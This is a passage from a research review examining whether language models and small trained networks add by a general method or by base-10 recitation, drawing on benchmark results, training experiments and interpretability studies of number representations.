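Each model first had to name these parts of the problem for base 10, then draw a diagram of how they depend on each other, then say what had changed, and finally give the method and the answer in the new base. Before each step, the researchers supplied the correct results of the earlier ones, which Wu and colleagues had not done in their prompts. By the last step, a model solving this example already had the base-10 answer and only had to turn 71 into 73.

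These scores are for the arithmetic problems. They are F1 scores, which run from 0 to 100 and combine the share of the items a model gave that were correct with the share of the correct items that it gave.

| Model | Answer in base 10 (first step) | Method in the new base | Answer in the new base |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.6 | 87.8 | 82.7 |
| o4-mini-high | 73.4 | 85.8 | 80.9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 86.0 | 76.3 | 70.6 |
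| DeepSeek-VL | 74.9 | 74.0 | 67.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.5 | 72.1 | 65.4 |
| Qwen3-VL Thinking | 71.9 | 69.8 | 63.2 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 85.1 | 59.1 | 52.4 |

Much of the shortfall in the last column probably comes from labelling the parts of a problem rather than from adding, so the scores are not the percentage of sums each model got right. GPT-5 scored only 85.6 for the answers in base 10, although GPT-4 had solved all 1,000 two-digit sums in that base two years earlier. Some items, such as EC + DD in base 16, are not decimal sums and so have no base-10 answer to find.

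The spread of the scores supports the same conclusion. Yang and colleagues report that GPT-5's base-10 answers averaged 85.6 points, with a standard deviation of 5.7. If each answer had counted only as right or wrong, the standard deviation would have been about 35. The scores must therefore include partial credit or be averages over groups of problems.

The method scores have a different flaw. In the printed examples, the method counted as correct for base 8 is to convert the numbers to base 10, add them, and convert the sum back. A model that added the columns directly in base 8 would be using a better method, but its method would not match the reference answer.

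The two answer columns can be compared only roughly, because the first step and the last are different tasks. GPT-5 scored about 3 points lower in the new base, and o4-mini-high scored 7.5 points higher. The two Llama models, which are not reasoning models, had the largest drops, 15 points for Maverick and 33 for Scout. These results would fit a gap that had narrowed most in models that write long reasoning, but Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-VL Thinking, which do write long reasoning, scored below Maverick in the new base. The researchers limited each response to 2,048 tokens, which may have been too few for some reasoning models.

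Yang and colleagues don't give separate scores for each base either, so readers can't tell whether base 8 is still easier for these models than base 9.

### Base 7 with the carrying rule in the prompt

In *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested addition more directly. They used arithmetic in bases 7 and 10 as one of their tasks for measuring how much a model gains from repeated attempts at a problem. They tested eight openly available reasoning models: four small models trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, two Qwen3 models from Alibaba, and two sizes of OpenAI's GPT-OSS.

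For each base, the researchers wrote 50 addition problems of each length from one to ten digits, and each model attempted every problem 32 times. The prompt for base 7 listed the digits and stated that when a digit sum reaches 7, the solver carries 1 to the next position. An unclear base therefore could not explain a model's errors. The model still had to know or work out the digit sums and keep track of the columns.

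In base 10, every model solved every addition problem at least once in its 32 attempts. For base 7, the published totals give only a minimum because they combine addition and multiplication. In at least 30 of the 80 combinations of model and length, the model solved each of the 50 additions at least once. The true number is probably well above 30, because this minimum assumes that no model ever failed at multiplying ten-digit numbers in base 10.

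Liu and colleagues report that the smallest model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, solved 8% of three-digit sums in base 7 on the first attempt (4 out of 50) and 98% within 32 attempts.

The first figure is no better than a model could achieve by ignoring the base. Unlike Wu and colleagues, these researchers did not remove sums whose answer is the same in base 10. If they drew all numbers with equal probability, about 14% of three-digit sums in base 7 have no carry and therefore have the same answer in base 10, so a model that always added in base 10 would get about 7 out of 50 right.

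The second figure rules out a solver who always ignores the base, since that solver would still have about 7 correct answers after 32 attempts, but it doesn't show that the model had a sound method. By the correction formula, the answer in base 7 is the decimal sum plus 3, 30 or 300 for each column that carries. Three columns allow eight combinations of carries, so a solver who added in base 10 and then guessed which columns carry would be right one time in eight. In 32 attempts, that solver would get about 99% of the sums right at least once.

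A model that finds the answer once in many attempts may be guessing at the very thing the test is meant to measure. First-attempt accuracy is the better measure here, and the researchers report it mostly in charts for base-7 addition.

Multiplication in base 7 was much harder. In 33 of the 80 combinations of model and length, more than half of the problems remained unsolved after 32 attempts, and the smallest model solved none with seven digits or more. Multiplication requires its own table of digit products and far longer written work, so these failures provide little evidence about addition.

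### The first word of the reasoning

Nguyen and colleagues gave base-7 sums, worded as in the 2023 prompts, to two of the small reasoning models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. By default, the models mostly went through the steps once and answered. When the researchers made the reasoning begin with a word such as "Okay", the models tended to recheck their work and try other methods, which raised their performance by up to 60%.

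The researchers trace this to the training data, which mixed solutions that go straight to the answer with others that stop to check and backtrack. The problems did not indicate which style their solutions would have, so the style of the models' solutions came to depend on superficial features, including the first word.

Reasoning at length did not always help, and the models did worse with it on questions about capital cities. In one response, the smaller model starts with Athens as the capital of Greece and ends with Thessaloniki.

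The result means that such a model's default score on arithmetic in different number bases can be far below what it is able to achieve. Similarly, a single worked example raised GPT-4's score in base 8 from 60.2% to 97.3%. Unlike a worked example, "Okay" contains no information about how to add, so the model must already have had whatever it needed to do better.

In one error that Nguyen and colleagues print, the model had the right digits for 66 + 50, which make 146, but it answered 116, the sum in base 10. The model may have made a mistake in combining the digits and reached 116 by chance, or a familiar base-10 result may have displaced the result of the written work.

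After its reasoning, the model wrote out a tidy solution for the reader, in which it added the carry to itself, got 2, did not use the 2, and again answered 116. A written solution can therefore look like column addition without being the source of the answer.

### Puzzles and formulas in other bases

GPT-3.5 solved 7 of Bhattacharya and colleagues' 15 number puzzles when letters stood for the unknown digits, and 7 when random pieces of text did. GPT-4o and o1-mini solved all 15 in both versions. The puzzles don't require working out the base, so this improvement probably has little to do with number bases. GPT-3.5's failures also don't follow the pattern of the addition test. It solved both versions of the puzzles for bases 9 and 11 but neither version for base 8, although base 8 is more common. With one puzzle per base in each version, this could easily be chance.

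Li and colleagues' test of OLMo 2 on base-2 formulas is more informative about how a model goes wrong. OLMo 2 dates from 2024 and is not a reasoning model, but researchers can compare its mistakes with its training text.

Li and colleagues took the twenty tokens that the model rated most likely at a given point in its answer and checked whether the likelier ones also occur more often with certain other tokens in the training text. A strong correlation suggests that the model was following a memorized association. They calculated the correlation separately for the words just before the token, the rest of the model's answer, and the question.

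In one case, OLMo 2 correctly halved a number but then converted the result to 180 instead of 150. The wrong answer correlated most strongly with the question, which contains numerals that tend to occur near 180 in the training text, and did not correlate with the words just before the mistake. The model had apparently calculated one step and filled in the next from an association.

This comes closer to a direct observation of recitation than any score can, but it is one example, and a correlation can't prove where a number came from. It also shows recitation in written reasoning, during the conversion between bases, which even a solver who knows both bases would have to calculate.

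### Changing the symbols instead of the base

Another way to make addition unfamiliar is to keep base 10 and replace the digits. If the letters A to J stand for 0 to 9, then 27 + 62 = 89 becomes CH + GC = IJ. Only the symbols change, and each column still carries at ten. Switching to base 9 instead keeps the familiar digits 0 to 8 but makes each column carry at nine.

| Change | Digits | A column overflows at | What the solver has to do differently |
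|---|---|---|---|
| Base 9 | familiar | nine | carry sooner and use some new digit sums |
| Letters for digits, base 10 | all new | ten | connect each letter with its value |
| Base 16 | six new | sixteen | all of these, except that carries come later |

The replacement test changes the symbols that stand for the digits but keeps the rules of addition. *Addition in Four Movements* notes that models that were good at ordinary addition have done poorly on it. Unfamiliar carries or missing digit sums can't be the reason, because the test changes neither the carries nor the digit sums. Either the models lost track of which symbol meant what, or their method depended on the usual numerals.

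A good score on decimal addition with letters in place of digits would show less than a good score in another base. A solver can translate CH + GC into 27 + 62, recall the decimal sum, and translate it back. Someone who had memorized every two-digit sum but knew no method of addition could pass this way. In base 9, memorized decimal sums are not enough, because the solver must also work out where to carry.

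A bad score is also hard to interpret, because ten arbitrary symbols are a lot to keep track of. Hu and Frank would call that a task demand, separate from the ability to add. The base-9 test has less of this problem because all its digits keep their usual values.

Bhattacharya and colleagues changed a different set of symbols, the signs for the operations. They took ten puzzles from linguistics competitions, each about the number words of a real language, with bases of 5, 6, 8, 20 or 24. Number words usually leave the operations out. English speakers say "twenty-three" rather than "twenty plus three", and in Drehu, a language of New Caledonia, the word for 31 combines one twenty, one and ten. The researchers replaced the number words with letters or made-up words so models could not rely on knowing the language.

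They then gave the puzzles to o1-mini and a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, in four versions. One version left the operations unmarked, as the languages do. The other three marked them with the usual + and × signs, with unfamiliar symbols, or with made-up words.

o1-mini solved nearly every problem when the operations were written with the usual signs. Both models did much worse without those signs, and marking the operations in an unfamiliar way did not reliably help. On average, the models did worse when both the numbers and the operations were made-up words than when the operations were left out. Telling o1-mini which base the language used helped when the operations were missing but otherwise tended to make its results worse.

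Once the notation was familiar, o1-mini could handle a number system built on twenty. This result doesn't quite carry over to column addition, because the puzzles give the values of the number words as ordinary decimal numerals. With the + and × signs in place, the solver can treat a base-20 puzzle as a set of equations and work entirely in base 10. The result does suggest that unfamiliar notation can be a bigger obstacle than an unfamiliar base, which is a reason to test the two separately.

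### Base 10 as a moving reference

In 2023, every model scored close to 100% on two-digit sums in base 10 with the direct prompt, so the gap between base 10 and another base nearly equaled the error rate in the other base. Newer models make errors only on harder sums, where base-10 accuracy is no longer a fixed reference. Bie and colleagues found that GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, both from 2025, still made mistakes in base-10 sums of up to 100 digits.

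Suppose a model gets each column right 98% of the time in base 10 and 95% of the time in base 9, with independent mistakes. The gap in its accuracy on whole sums then depends heavily on how long the sums are.

| Columns | Accuracy in base 10 | Accuracy in base 9 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 96% | 90% | 6 points |
| 20 | 67% | 36% | 31 points |
| 100 | 13% | 1% | 13 points |

The model and its skills are the same in all three rows. The gap between bases is small for very short sums, because the model rarely fails in either base, and for very long ones, because it fails in both. Researchers who reported only the last row could wrongly conclude that the gap had nearly closed since 2023. Comparing the accuracy per column of digits avoids this error, as long as the mistakes are independent.

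No model could store the sums of all pairs of hundred-digit numbers, so a model that adds numbers this long by recitation can only be using memorized steps specific to base 10.

### Long written reasoning

When GPT-4 answered the direct prompt in 2023, it usually wrote little before giving its answer. A reasoning model can write thousands of tokens first. The models in Liu and colleagues' tests used an average of 2,702 tokens to add base-10 numbers of one to ten digits, which a person can do with one line of carries and one line for the answer. GPT-OSS-120B used only 115 tokens for single-digit additions.

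With that much room, a model can use the conversion method, add the columns as well, and compare the results, as the small model did when it reached 146 twice. It can then use a few hundred more tokens to correct a mistake that would have made GPT-4's answer wrong.

This weakens half of the original argument. A large gap in accuracy is still evidence that something in the model's addition depends on base 10. But a small gap no longer shows that the model has a general procedure, because a model that can add only in base 10 may convert the numbers so carefully that it almost never makes a mistake. Wu and colleagues could expect such conversion to cause errors, but in a model that checks its work, the only sign of it may be a longer output.

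One could measure that directly by comparing how many tokens a model needs for the same sums in two bases. A person who is fluent in base 10 and has just learned base 7 might get every sum right in both but take five times as long in base 7. The published averages don't show whether models behave this way, because they differ in both base and operation. Liu and colleagues report an average of 7,391 tokens for multiplication in base 7 and 2,702 for addition in base 10.

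These models had to stop at 10,240 tokens, and the average length for some types of problem was at that limit, so nearly every attempt at them reached it. A model that fails in this way may have been using a correct method that took too many tokens. Its score then depends on the token limit as much as on its skill, and the limit affects scores more outside base 10 if models need more steps there.

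On the other hand, written reasoning gives researchers a record of the steps, which the 2023 scores could not. They can see whether a model converted the numbers, added columns, or did both, and which digit sums it got wrong. The response that ended in 116 is a reason not to trust such a record completely. The record is most useful when researchers can check that the answer follows from the steps, and can change a step to see whether the answer changes too.

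### Handing the sum to a program

Many systems can now write a short program, run it and report the result. In Python, int("27", 9) reads 27 as a base-9 numeral and returns twenty-five. A program can read both numbers this way, add them and write the sum in base 9 by repeated division. This is the same conversion route, but the computer follows it without arithmetic slips.

Such a program is a general procedure in the test's sense, but Python supplies the procedure. A right answer therefore doesn't show what the model learned about addition from its base-10 examples, which is what Wu and colleagues set out to test.

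Even here, common bases have a small advantage. Python has built-in commands for writing a number in base 2, 8 or 16, but for base 9 the program needs a loop. A model that makes programming mistakes could therefore still do worse in base 9.

Webb and colleagues' defence of using code in the letter puzzles is reasonable when the question is whether a system can solve a problem. Someone who wants a correct hexadecimal sum has no reason to care whether the system added the columns or ran a program. But to test the model's own method of addition, a researcher has to switch the tools off and report having done so.

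A model's choice of method also does not show which methods it has. Nguyen and colleagues trained small models on school maths problems, with half the solutions in prose and half in Python. Models that saw only one kind of solution per problem increasingly settled on either prose or code for any given question, while models that saw both kinds for each problem kept using both, even though the share of code in the training data was the same. A model that always writes a program for base-9 sums may therefore also be able to add column by column, and vice versa.

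A researcher could give a model the same sums and have it answer immediately, with written reasoning, and with code. A model that succeeds with written reasoning but not when answering immediately can work out sums it can't answer at once. If it succeeds only with code, it understands the base but can't reliably do the addition itself. A model that fails even with code has probably misread the problem. The 2023 experiment needed a separate comprehension check to detect such misreadings.

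## Models trained to add in other bases

Wu and colleagues could not find out how many base-9 sums GPT-4 had been trained on. Researchers who train their own networks can choose that number. If they train one network on base-10 sums and another of the same design on equally many base-9 sums, neither base is more familiar, so any difference in accuracy must come from the base or from the design of the network.

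If a network learns column addition from a million base-9 sums, that shows networks can learn the method, but not which method a model like GPT-4 uses. GPT-4 learned from ordinary text, in which sums are rare and mostly decimal.

### Bases 10, 15 and 16

For *Convergent Evolution*, the researchers trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on six-digit addition in base 10, base 15 or base 16. They then tested, as they had with pretrained models, whether a simple classifier could read remainders from the networks' representations of number tokens.

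The classifier could perfectly read the remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10 from the base-10 network, and it could read those for 3, 5 and 15 from the base-15 network. It did no better than chance on the base-16 network. Since training in base 15 produced the equivalent remainders for 15, networks have no built-in bias toward decimal remainders.

The researchers explain the difference with the Chinese remainder theorem. In base 15, the digit to write in a column is the remainder when the column's total is divided by 15. Because 15 is 3 × 5, and 3 and 5 have no common factor, a network can work out this digit from the remainders after dividing by 3 and by 5. To add eleven and eight, for example, it can find that the total leaves 1 when divided by 3 and 4 when divided by 5. The only number from 0 to 14 that fits both is 4. Base 10 splits in the same way into 2 and 5.

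Base 16 can't be split this way, because its smaller factors are 2, 4 and 8. Three and eleven, for example, leave the same remainder when divided by any of these, so the network can't use those remainders to distinguish them. The researchers suggest that training therefore puts too little pressure on the network to learn the remainders.

This could matter for the 2023 test, because its four unusual bases, 8, 9, 11 and 16, are all primes or powers of a prime and so don't split, while base 10 does. If splitting made addition easier to learn, base 10 would have an advantage unrelated to familiarity.

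*Convergent Evolution* does not report how accurately the three networks added. Its statement that the base-16 network "learns no better than random guessing" refers only to the remainders. Another of its experiments shows that a network can add without readable remainders. With every number up to 999 as a single token, one network learned to solve sums that were not in its training data, although the classifier's results stayed near chance.

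### Accuracy after equal numbers of examples

*Investigating the Limitations of Transformers with Simple Arithmetic Tasks* reports accuracy by base for T5, a language model with 220 million parameters, trained on 1,000 sums in each base. The numbers were equivalent to 15 decimal digits, so their length depended on the base. The lengths in this table are calculated.

| Base | Digits in the longest numbers | T5 after pretraining on text | Same network without pretraining |
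|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 99.9% | 0% |
| 3 | 32 | 99.9% | 0% |
| 10 | 15 | 99.3% | 0% |
| 19 | 12 | 97.6% | 0% |

The base-19 sums had the fewest columns, so length can't explain T5's lower score in that base. The larger number of digit pairs to learn could explain it, because the same number of problems gives less practice with each pair. A set of 1,000 sums contains each pair of base-3 digits about a hundred times as often as each pair of base-19 digits.

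The networks without pretraining would have allowed a fairer comparison of the four bases, since all were new to them, but they solved none of the problems. The researchers infer that pretraining helped in some way other than memorization, since T5 also did well in the rare bases. But pretraining may have helped without teaching T5 a method of addition. The problems labelled every digit with its place, so much of the task was to match digits with the same label and write the labels in order.

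The numbers were so long that almost all the test sums must have been new to T5, but none were longer than the numbers in the training sums.

*Scaling Behavior for Large Language Models regarding Numeral Systems* compares base 10 with much larger bases, treating each group of two or three decimal digits as a single digit in base 100 or base 1000. Networks trained from scratch needed less data in base 10, and this held for larger networks too. One likely reason is that there are only 100 pairs of digits to add in base 10, compared with 10,000 in base 100 and a million in base 1000. The advantage of base 10 shrank when the researchers started from Pythia, a language model whose earlier training had used base-1000 tokens.

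The size of the base can therefore affect learning even when the bases are equally familiar. But this effect should be small for bases 8, 9 and 11, which are close to 10.

### Training on a single base-7 sum

In *Learning-at-Criticality in Large Language Models for Quantum Field Theory and Beyond*, Cai, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B, a language model Alibaba released in 2024, on a single sum in base 7, 6454502 + 1214210 = 11002012. They used reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts and training strengthens the steps that lead to a reward. The reward depended only on the final answer.

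The researchers then tested the model on 128 other sums of seven-digit numbers in base 7. Its accuracy peaked at about 7%, or nine sums, around the time it learned to solve the training sum reliably. With further training, it still solved that sum but did worse on the others, as one would expect if it was increasingly reproducing a single solution.

There are about 500 billion sums of two seven-digit numbers in base 7, so the model could not have memorized the test answers. Adding in base 10 gives the right answer only when the base-7 sum has no carry, which is true of about 1.5% of sums if the researchers chose the numbers uniformly at random. A model that always added in base 10 would then solve about two of the 128 sums, so ignoring the base would not explain the model's score either.

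Cai and colleagues conclude that the model gained "genuinely generalizable, algorithmic understanding" from one example. This claims too much, because the model only had to learn to follow the instructions for column addition that were already in the prompt. These were to work from right to left, write down the remainder after dividing each column's total by 7, and carry the quotient.

The model could already do some of this before training. In an earlier wrong answer to 3304461 + 1555230, it correctly split eight into a carry of 1 and a remainder of 1. But it also gave 4 + 5 as 12 and worked through eight columns, although the numbers have only seven digits. These errors look more like mistakes in execution than ignorance of base 7.

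After training, the model solved the same problem correctly. Its printed solution goes through these steps, from right to left.

| Column | Decimal addition | Total in base 7 | Digit written | Carry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 + 0 = 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 + 3 = 9 | 12 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 4 + 2 + 1 = 7 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 + 5 + 1 = 10 | 13 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 + 5 + 1 = 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| 6 | 3 + 5 = 8 | 11 | 1 | 1 |
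| 7 | 3 + 1 + 1 = 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

The answer is 5163021. The model used the same method as the earlier worked example of 47 + 58 in base 9. In the second column, it took 6 + 3 = 9 from the base-10 table and then split nine into one seven and two ones. The prompt had told it not to convert to base 10, and it didn't convert the two numbers, but it found every column total in decimal.

The same steps would work in base 9 if 9 replaced 7, so the procedure is general and takes the base as an input. Yet it relies on memorized decimal facts, which in base 7 go up to 6 + 6 + 1. A model can therefore depend on base 10 for its digit sums even if its method also works in other bases.

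Such a model does not necessarily have a large gap either. In this problem, only four columns needed the extra step of splitting a total into a carry and a remainder. Converting both numbers to base 10 and the result back would take 32 operations, using the same counting method that gives seven for a two-digit sum.

All 128 test sums had the same base and length as the training sum, so the experiment does not show whether the model could extend the method to longer numbers or to another base.

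### A small transformer trained in base 2

In *Arithmetic with Language Models*, Maltoni and Ferrara (2023) trained a small transformer of about 701,000 parameters from scratch on binary addition. The problems were all 16,384 sums of two numbers from 0 to 127, with each number written in seven binary digits. The researchers used three quarters of the sums for training and the rest for testing. The network solved all the test sums after fewer than 50 passes through the training data.

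The same network was trained on the same problems with random answers to measure how long memorization would take. After 1,000 passes through the problems, it gave only 87.8% of those answers correctly. The network learned real addition far faster, so it probably did not memorize each sum separately.

The test sums were new, but most of them were similar to sums in the training data. Maltoni and Ferrara therefore tried a harder split, withholding from training every sum whose two numbers were both between 32 and 95. Accuracy on the withheld sums fell to 93.7%. When they instead withheld an equally large group of problems with similar digits, accuracy stayed at 100%.

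The researchers take this as evidence that the network doesn't add column by column. They propose that it converts the digits into an internal measure of each number's size, estimates the size of the sum, and converts that estimate back into digits. These estimates would be less reliable for a range of sizes missing from the training data. A column method wouldn't have this problem, because the remaining training sums still contained every pair of digits in every column.

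But a network that processed the two leading columns together could have made the same mistakes without representing size. The numbers from 32 to 95 are exactly those whose seven-digit binary numerals begin with 01 or 10. Withholding sums of two such numbers therefore removed four of the sixteen possible combinations of first two digits from the training data, while the other division removed none.

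Maltoni and Ferrara also found that the network could no longer add correctly when they removed information about size from its internal states, which supports their explanation. Neither explanation involves the school method, so a network can solve every sum in a random test without using it.

All the numbers had the same fixed length, so the experiment doesn't show whether the network could have added longer ones.

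### Sums longer than those in training

A general procedure for addition should work for numbers of any length. T5 usually failed this test, even in base 10. After training on numbers of up to 15 digits, even the version with 3 billion parameters solved no 20-digit sums. After training on numbers of up to 50 digits, that version solved 98.8% of 60-digit sums, but the smaller versions did much worse.

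Some mistakes had little to do with adding. One version, trained on numbers of up to 30 digits, wrote the correct place labels at the start of a 60-digit answer, skipped ten labels in the middle, and then continued to the end.

Networks designed to repeat the same operation have done better. In *Neural GPUs Learn Algorithms* (2015), Kaiser and Sutskever used binary numbers of up to 20 digits to train a network that repeats its steps more often for longer inputs. Of the 729 versions they trained, many could usually handle 40 or even 200 digits, but only a few made no errors with 2,000.

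The network performed worse in base 10 than in the base with fewer digit sums to learn. It had not been trained on ordinary text, so it had no extra practice with base 10.

Price, Zaremba and Sutskever (2016), in *Extensions and Limitations of the Neural GPU*, found that their trained networks solved more than 99% of random sums much longer than those in training, but often failed when a carry had to pass through many columns. Random tests almost never include such a case, because the chance that a carry continues for 20 columns in a random binary sum is about one in a million. High accuracy on new, longer sums therefore does not prove that a network has learned the whole procedure.

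Showing the intermediate steps during training may help with this. *Exact Learning of Arithmetic with Differentiable Agents* (2025) reports a network that learned binary and decimal arithmetic this way. It made no errors on the long, highly regular problems its researchers could test, a type that had caused trouble for the earlier network.

The layout of the problem also matters. In *A Group Theoretic Analysis of the Symmetries Underlying Base Addition*, Dawes, Segert and colleagues (2025) trained very small recurrent networks, which read one item at a time and keep a memory of earlier items. The networks received the digits column by column from the right, as in the school method. They learned from every sum of three-digit numbers in base 3, 4 or 5 and were then tested on six-digit numbers.

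The networks learned ordinary carrying, and Dawes and colleagues report that even such simple networks can generalize far beyond their training data with this layout. But the layout makes the task easier by lining up the digits, so the network only has to add each pair and store the carry.

Dawes and colleagues also trained networks on other carrying rules. In one version of base 3, the symbol 2 stands for one and the symbol 1 stands for two, so the carry is written as 2. Under other rules, the amount carried depends on which digits are being added. There are 3 possible rules for two-digit addition in base 3, 16 in base 4 and 125 in base 5, although some fail with longer numbers.

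The networks learned rules with a simpler structure more easily, even though they had the same amount of training with each rule. A model can therefore perform better with one rule than another even when it is equally familiar with both. However, the 2023 test used the ordinary carrying rule in every base, so differences in the rules' structure can't explain its results.

### Transfer from one base to another

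No published study appears to have trained a network to add in one base and then tested it in another without further training. In the experiments with small networks, each network usually learned only one base, so it didn't need the base as an input. Its accuracy therefore can't show whether it could have learned a general procedure for all bases.

A more direct test would train one network on sums in bases 7, 8, 9, 10 and 12, with the base stated each time, and then give it sums in base 11. All the digits would be familiar from base 12, but the network would have to apply what it had learned to carrying at eleven, which was not in its training.

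The closest existing evidence comes from multiplication. Price and colleagues found that their smallest network could not learn decimal multiplication, either directly or after learning binary multiplication. It succeeded when it learned base 2, then base 4, then base 10, but struggled when the middle step was base 5. Larger networks succeeded with either middle step.

Practice in one base can therefore help a network learn another. But these networks also trained on decimal problems before the researchers tested them in base 10, so the experiment does not show that they could multiply in a base they had never seen.

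## Evidence from inside the models

Researchers can also look for a model's method in its internal activity. For 27 + 62 in base 9, the conversion route produces 81 as an intermediate result and the correction route produces 89, while column addition needs neither number. Finding 81 or 89 inside a model while it works on this problem would therefore be evidence about which route it used, which the answer alone can't provide.

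### Probes and interventions

A language model processes text in a series of layers. At each layer it holds a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Llama-3.1-8B, a 2024 model from Meta, has 32 layers, with 4,096 activations per token in each layer. In each layer, attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, and a block of neurons then transforms the information at each token.

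A probe is a small formula that researchers train to predict some fact from the activations. For example, they might give a model many numbers, record the activations, and fit a formula that predicts each number's last digit. If the formula also works for numbers that weren't used to fit it, the activations contain the last digit in an easily readable form. The classifiers used to test for remainders in *Convergent Evolution* were probes.

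A probe can't show that the model uses the information it detects. The last digit might be readable only because it was in the text, without affecting the answer. To test this, researchers use causal interventions, in which they change the activations while the model is running and see whether the answer changes as predicted. They can disable a component, copy activations from one problem into another, or push the activations towards a chosen value.

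Interventions can mislead too. A model may hold the same information in several places, so changing it in one place may have little effect. A very large change can put the model in a state that never occurs in normal use, and its behaviour there may be weak evidence of how it usually works.

Both tools require access to the activations. OpenAI has not released GPT-4's parameters, so outside researchers can't use these tools to explain its scores from 2023. The studies below used openly available models, most with 6 to 9 billion parameters.

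### How models add in base 10

Levy and Geva (2025), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, tested Llama 3 8B on 5,000 sums of seven numbers each. Most of its wrong answers were off by an exact multiple of 10 or 100. If the correct answer is 833, for example, the model is more likely to answer 823 or 633 than 831 or 834. In sums of four to eight numbers, about 80% of the errors affected only one digit of the answer.

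Llama 3's errors suggest that it works with separate digits. A model that estimated the size of the total would more often be wrong by a small amount. Maltoni and Ferrara proposed that their small binary network makes such estimates.

Levy and Geva then used probes on Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. They gave the models each number from 1 to 2,000 and trained a probe for each of its digits in various bases. The table shows how often the probes got every digit right for numbers left out of training, averaged over all but the earliest layers.

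| Model | Base 5 | Base 8 | Base 9 | Base 10 | Base 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 67% | 6% | 7% | 91% | 8% |
| Mistral 7B | 72% | 5% | 8% | 92% | 12% |

Numbers up to 2,000 have at most four digits in bases 8, 9, 10 and 11, so length doesn't explain the difference. Tokenization doesn't explain it either, because Mistral has a token for each digit and Llama 3 has one for every number up to 999. The figures for base 5 may be higher because 5 divides 10, so a number's last digit in base 10 determines its last digit in base 5.

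*Convergent Evolution* examined only the input to its pretrained models. Levy and Geva also found little sign of base-9 digits in later layers. But their prompts contained only the number and didn't mention another base, so a model might still form base-9 digits when a problem requires them.

Levy and Geva altered Llama 3's activations to test whether the model uses decimal digits. They gave it problems such as 375 + 0 and tried to change one digit by five, for example turning 375 into 325. The model gave exactly the intended answer in 15% of cases for the hundreds digit, 10% for the tens and 15% for the units. About half of the answers were close to the intended one. A similar change based on the number's overall size succeeded less than 1% of the time.

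The digits therefore affect the answer, but with success rates this low, something else may affect it too. Levy and Geva suggest that the model may also represent numbers in other ways, or may have passed the information on before they changed it.

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) propose a way that models could add numbers. In the three models they studied, including the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, each number has a position on several circles at once. One circle has a period of 10, so 3, 13 and 23 share a position on it. Another has a period of 2 and separates odd numbers from even ones. The models also represent each number's size along a roughly straight line, at least in GPT-J for numbers below 100. Together, the circles and the line form a helix, the shape of a corkscrew.

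The proposed method is to add angles, as when moving the hand of a clock. On the circle with a period of 10, each step is 36°, so 7 is at 252° and 6 is at 216°. Their sum is 468°, a full turn plus 108°, which is the position of 3, the last digit of 7 + 6 = 13. Other circles and the measure of size supply the rest of the answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark's interventions are strong evidence that the helix is involved in addition and subtraction.

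In this method, the base is the number of steps around a circle. Column addition in base 9 would need a circle with nine steps of 40°, which puts 7 at 280° and 6 at 240°. Their sum is 520°, a full turn plus 160°. That is the position of 4, the digit to write in base 9. A model that has only circles for 2, 5 and 10 can add decimal numbers it has never seen together, but it can't get a base-9 digit directly this way.

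According to Kantamneni and Tegmark's summary, Nikankin and colleagues (2024) claim that models do arithmetic with rules of thumb built into particular neurons, and have no definite algorithm. In an invented example, one rule might favour answers ending in 3 when the two numbers end in 1 and 2, and another might favour answers in the low eighties when both numbers are slightly above 40. Neither rule can solve 41 + 42 alone, but together they single out 83.

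The two accounts may be more compatible than they seem, because a group of neurons that each follow a narrow rule could together add angles in the way Kantamneni and Tegmark describe.

On either account, a model can calculate sums without memorising the answers or having a general method of addition. Llama 3 8B solves about half of all sums of seven two-digit numbers. There are about 100 trillion such sums, far more than any training text could contain, so the model must calculate most of its correct answers. But the circles or rules it uses may work only for decimal numbers. Such a model could be nearly perfect in base 10 and fail in base 9 without having memorised any whole sums. It would still count as reciting in Wu and colleagues' sense, because its steps would work only in base 10.

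### Months, weekdays and hours

A model can also use decimal addition for a problem that isn't decimal. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as what month is six months after August. The model had to answer without writing out any steps.

Months behave like the units column in base 12, with December as 0. August is the eighth month, so counting six months on from August gives fourteen, or one twelve and two. The digit 2 stands for February, and the carry is the change of year. Earlier work had found that Llama-3.1-8B represents the months in a circle, so the model could have reached February by moving six places around that circle, without any decimal addition.

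Feucht and colleagues first looked for where the model combines the two parts of the question. They copied a small part of the activations from one question into another. If they copied only the month from "six months after October" into "two months after April", the answer should change to December, two months after October. Copying the month worked 93% of the time just before the block of neurons in layer 18, but mostly failed just after it, where they could copy the result instead. They found much the same for weekdays, hours and ordinary sums, so the model appears to combine the inputs in layer 18 in all four tasks.

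Before layers 22 to 25, the researchers couldn't reliably find the circle of months at the place where the answer forms. This suggests that the model doesn't use that circle to calculate the total.

Next, the researchers copied activations from 6 + 8 into questions about months. The model then tended to answer February, the 14th month counting from January, whatever the question was. It gave that answer about as often as it answers such questions correctly without interference.

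The reverse test gives the best evidence for a decimal total. When the researchers copied activations from "six months after August" into an unrelated sum, the model tended to answer 14, a number that appears in neither the question nor its answer. Across all the month questions, it gave the expected total, or that total plus 100, in more than 60% of interventions, and it never named a month. Totals of 9 and 21 both lead to September, but they produced different numbers, so at this point the model still had the full total and had not yet reduced it to a month.

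Feucht and colleagues also trained probes on ordinary sums and found circles with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. The smaller circles also appeared in the questions about months, weekdays and hours, although the natural periods there are 12, 7 and 24. *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a plain-language account by Goodfire, the company behind the study, uses 6 + 8 as an example. The total, 14, leaves a remainder of 0 when divided by 2 and a remainder of 4 when divided by 5 or 10, and these remainders give its positions on the circles with those periods. Larger circles distinguish 14 from other numbers with the same remainders, such as 4 and 24.

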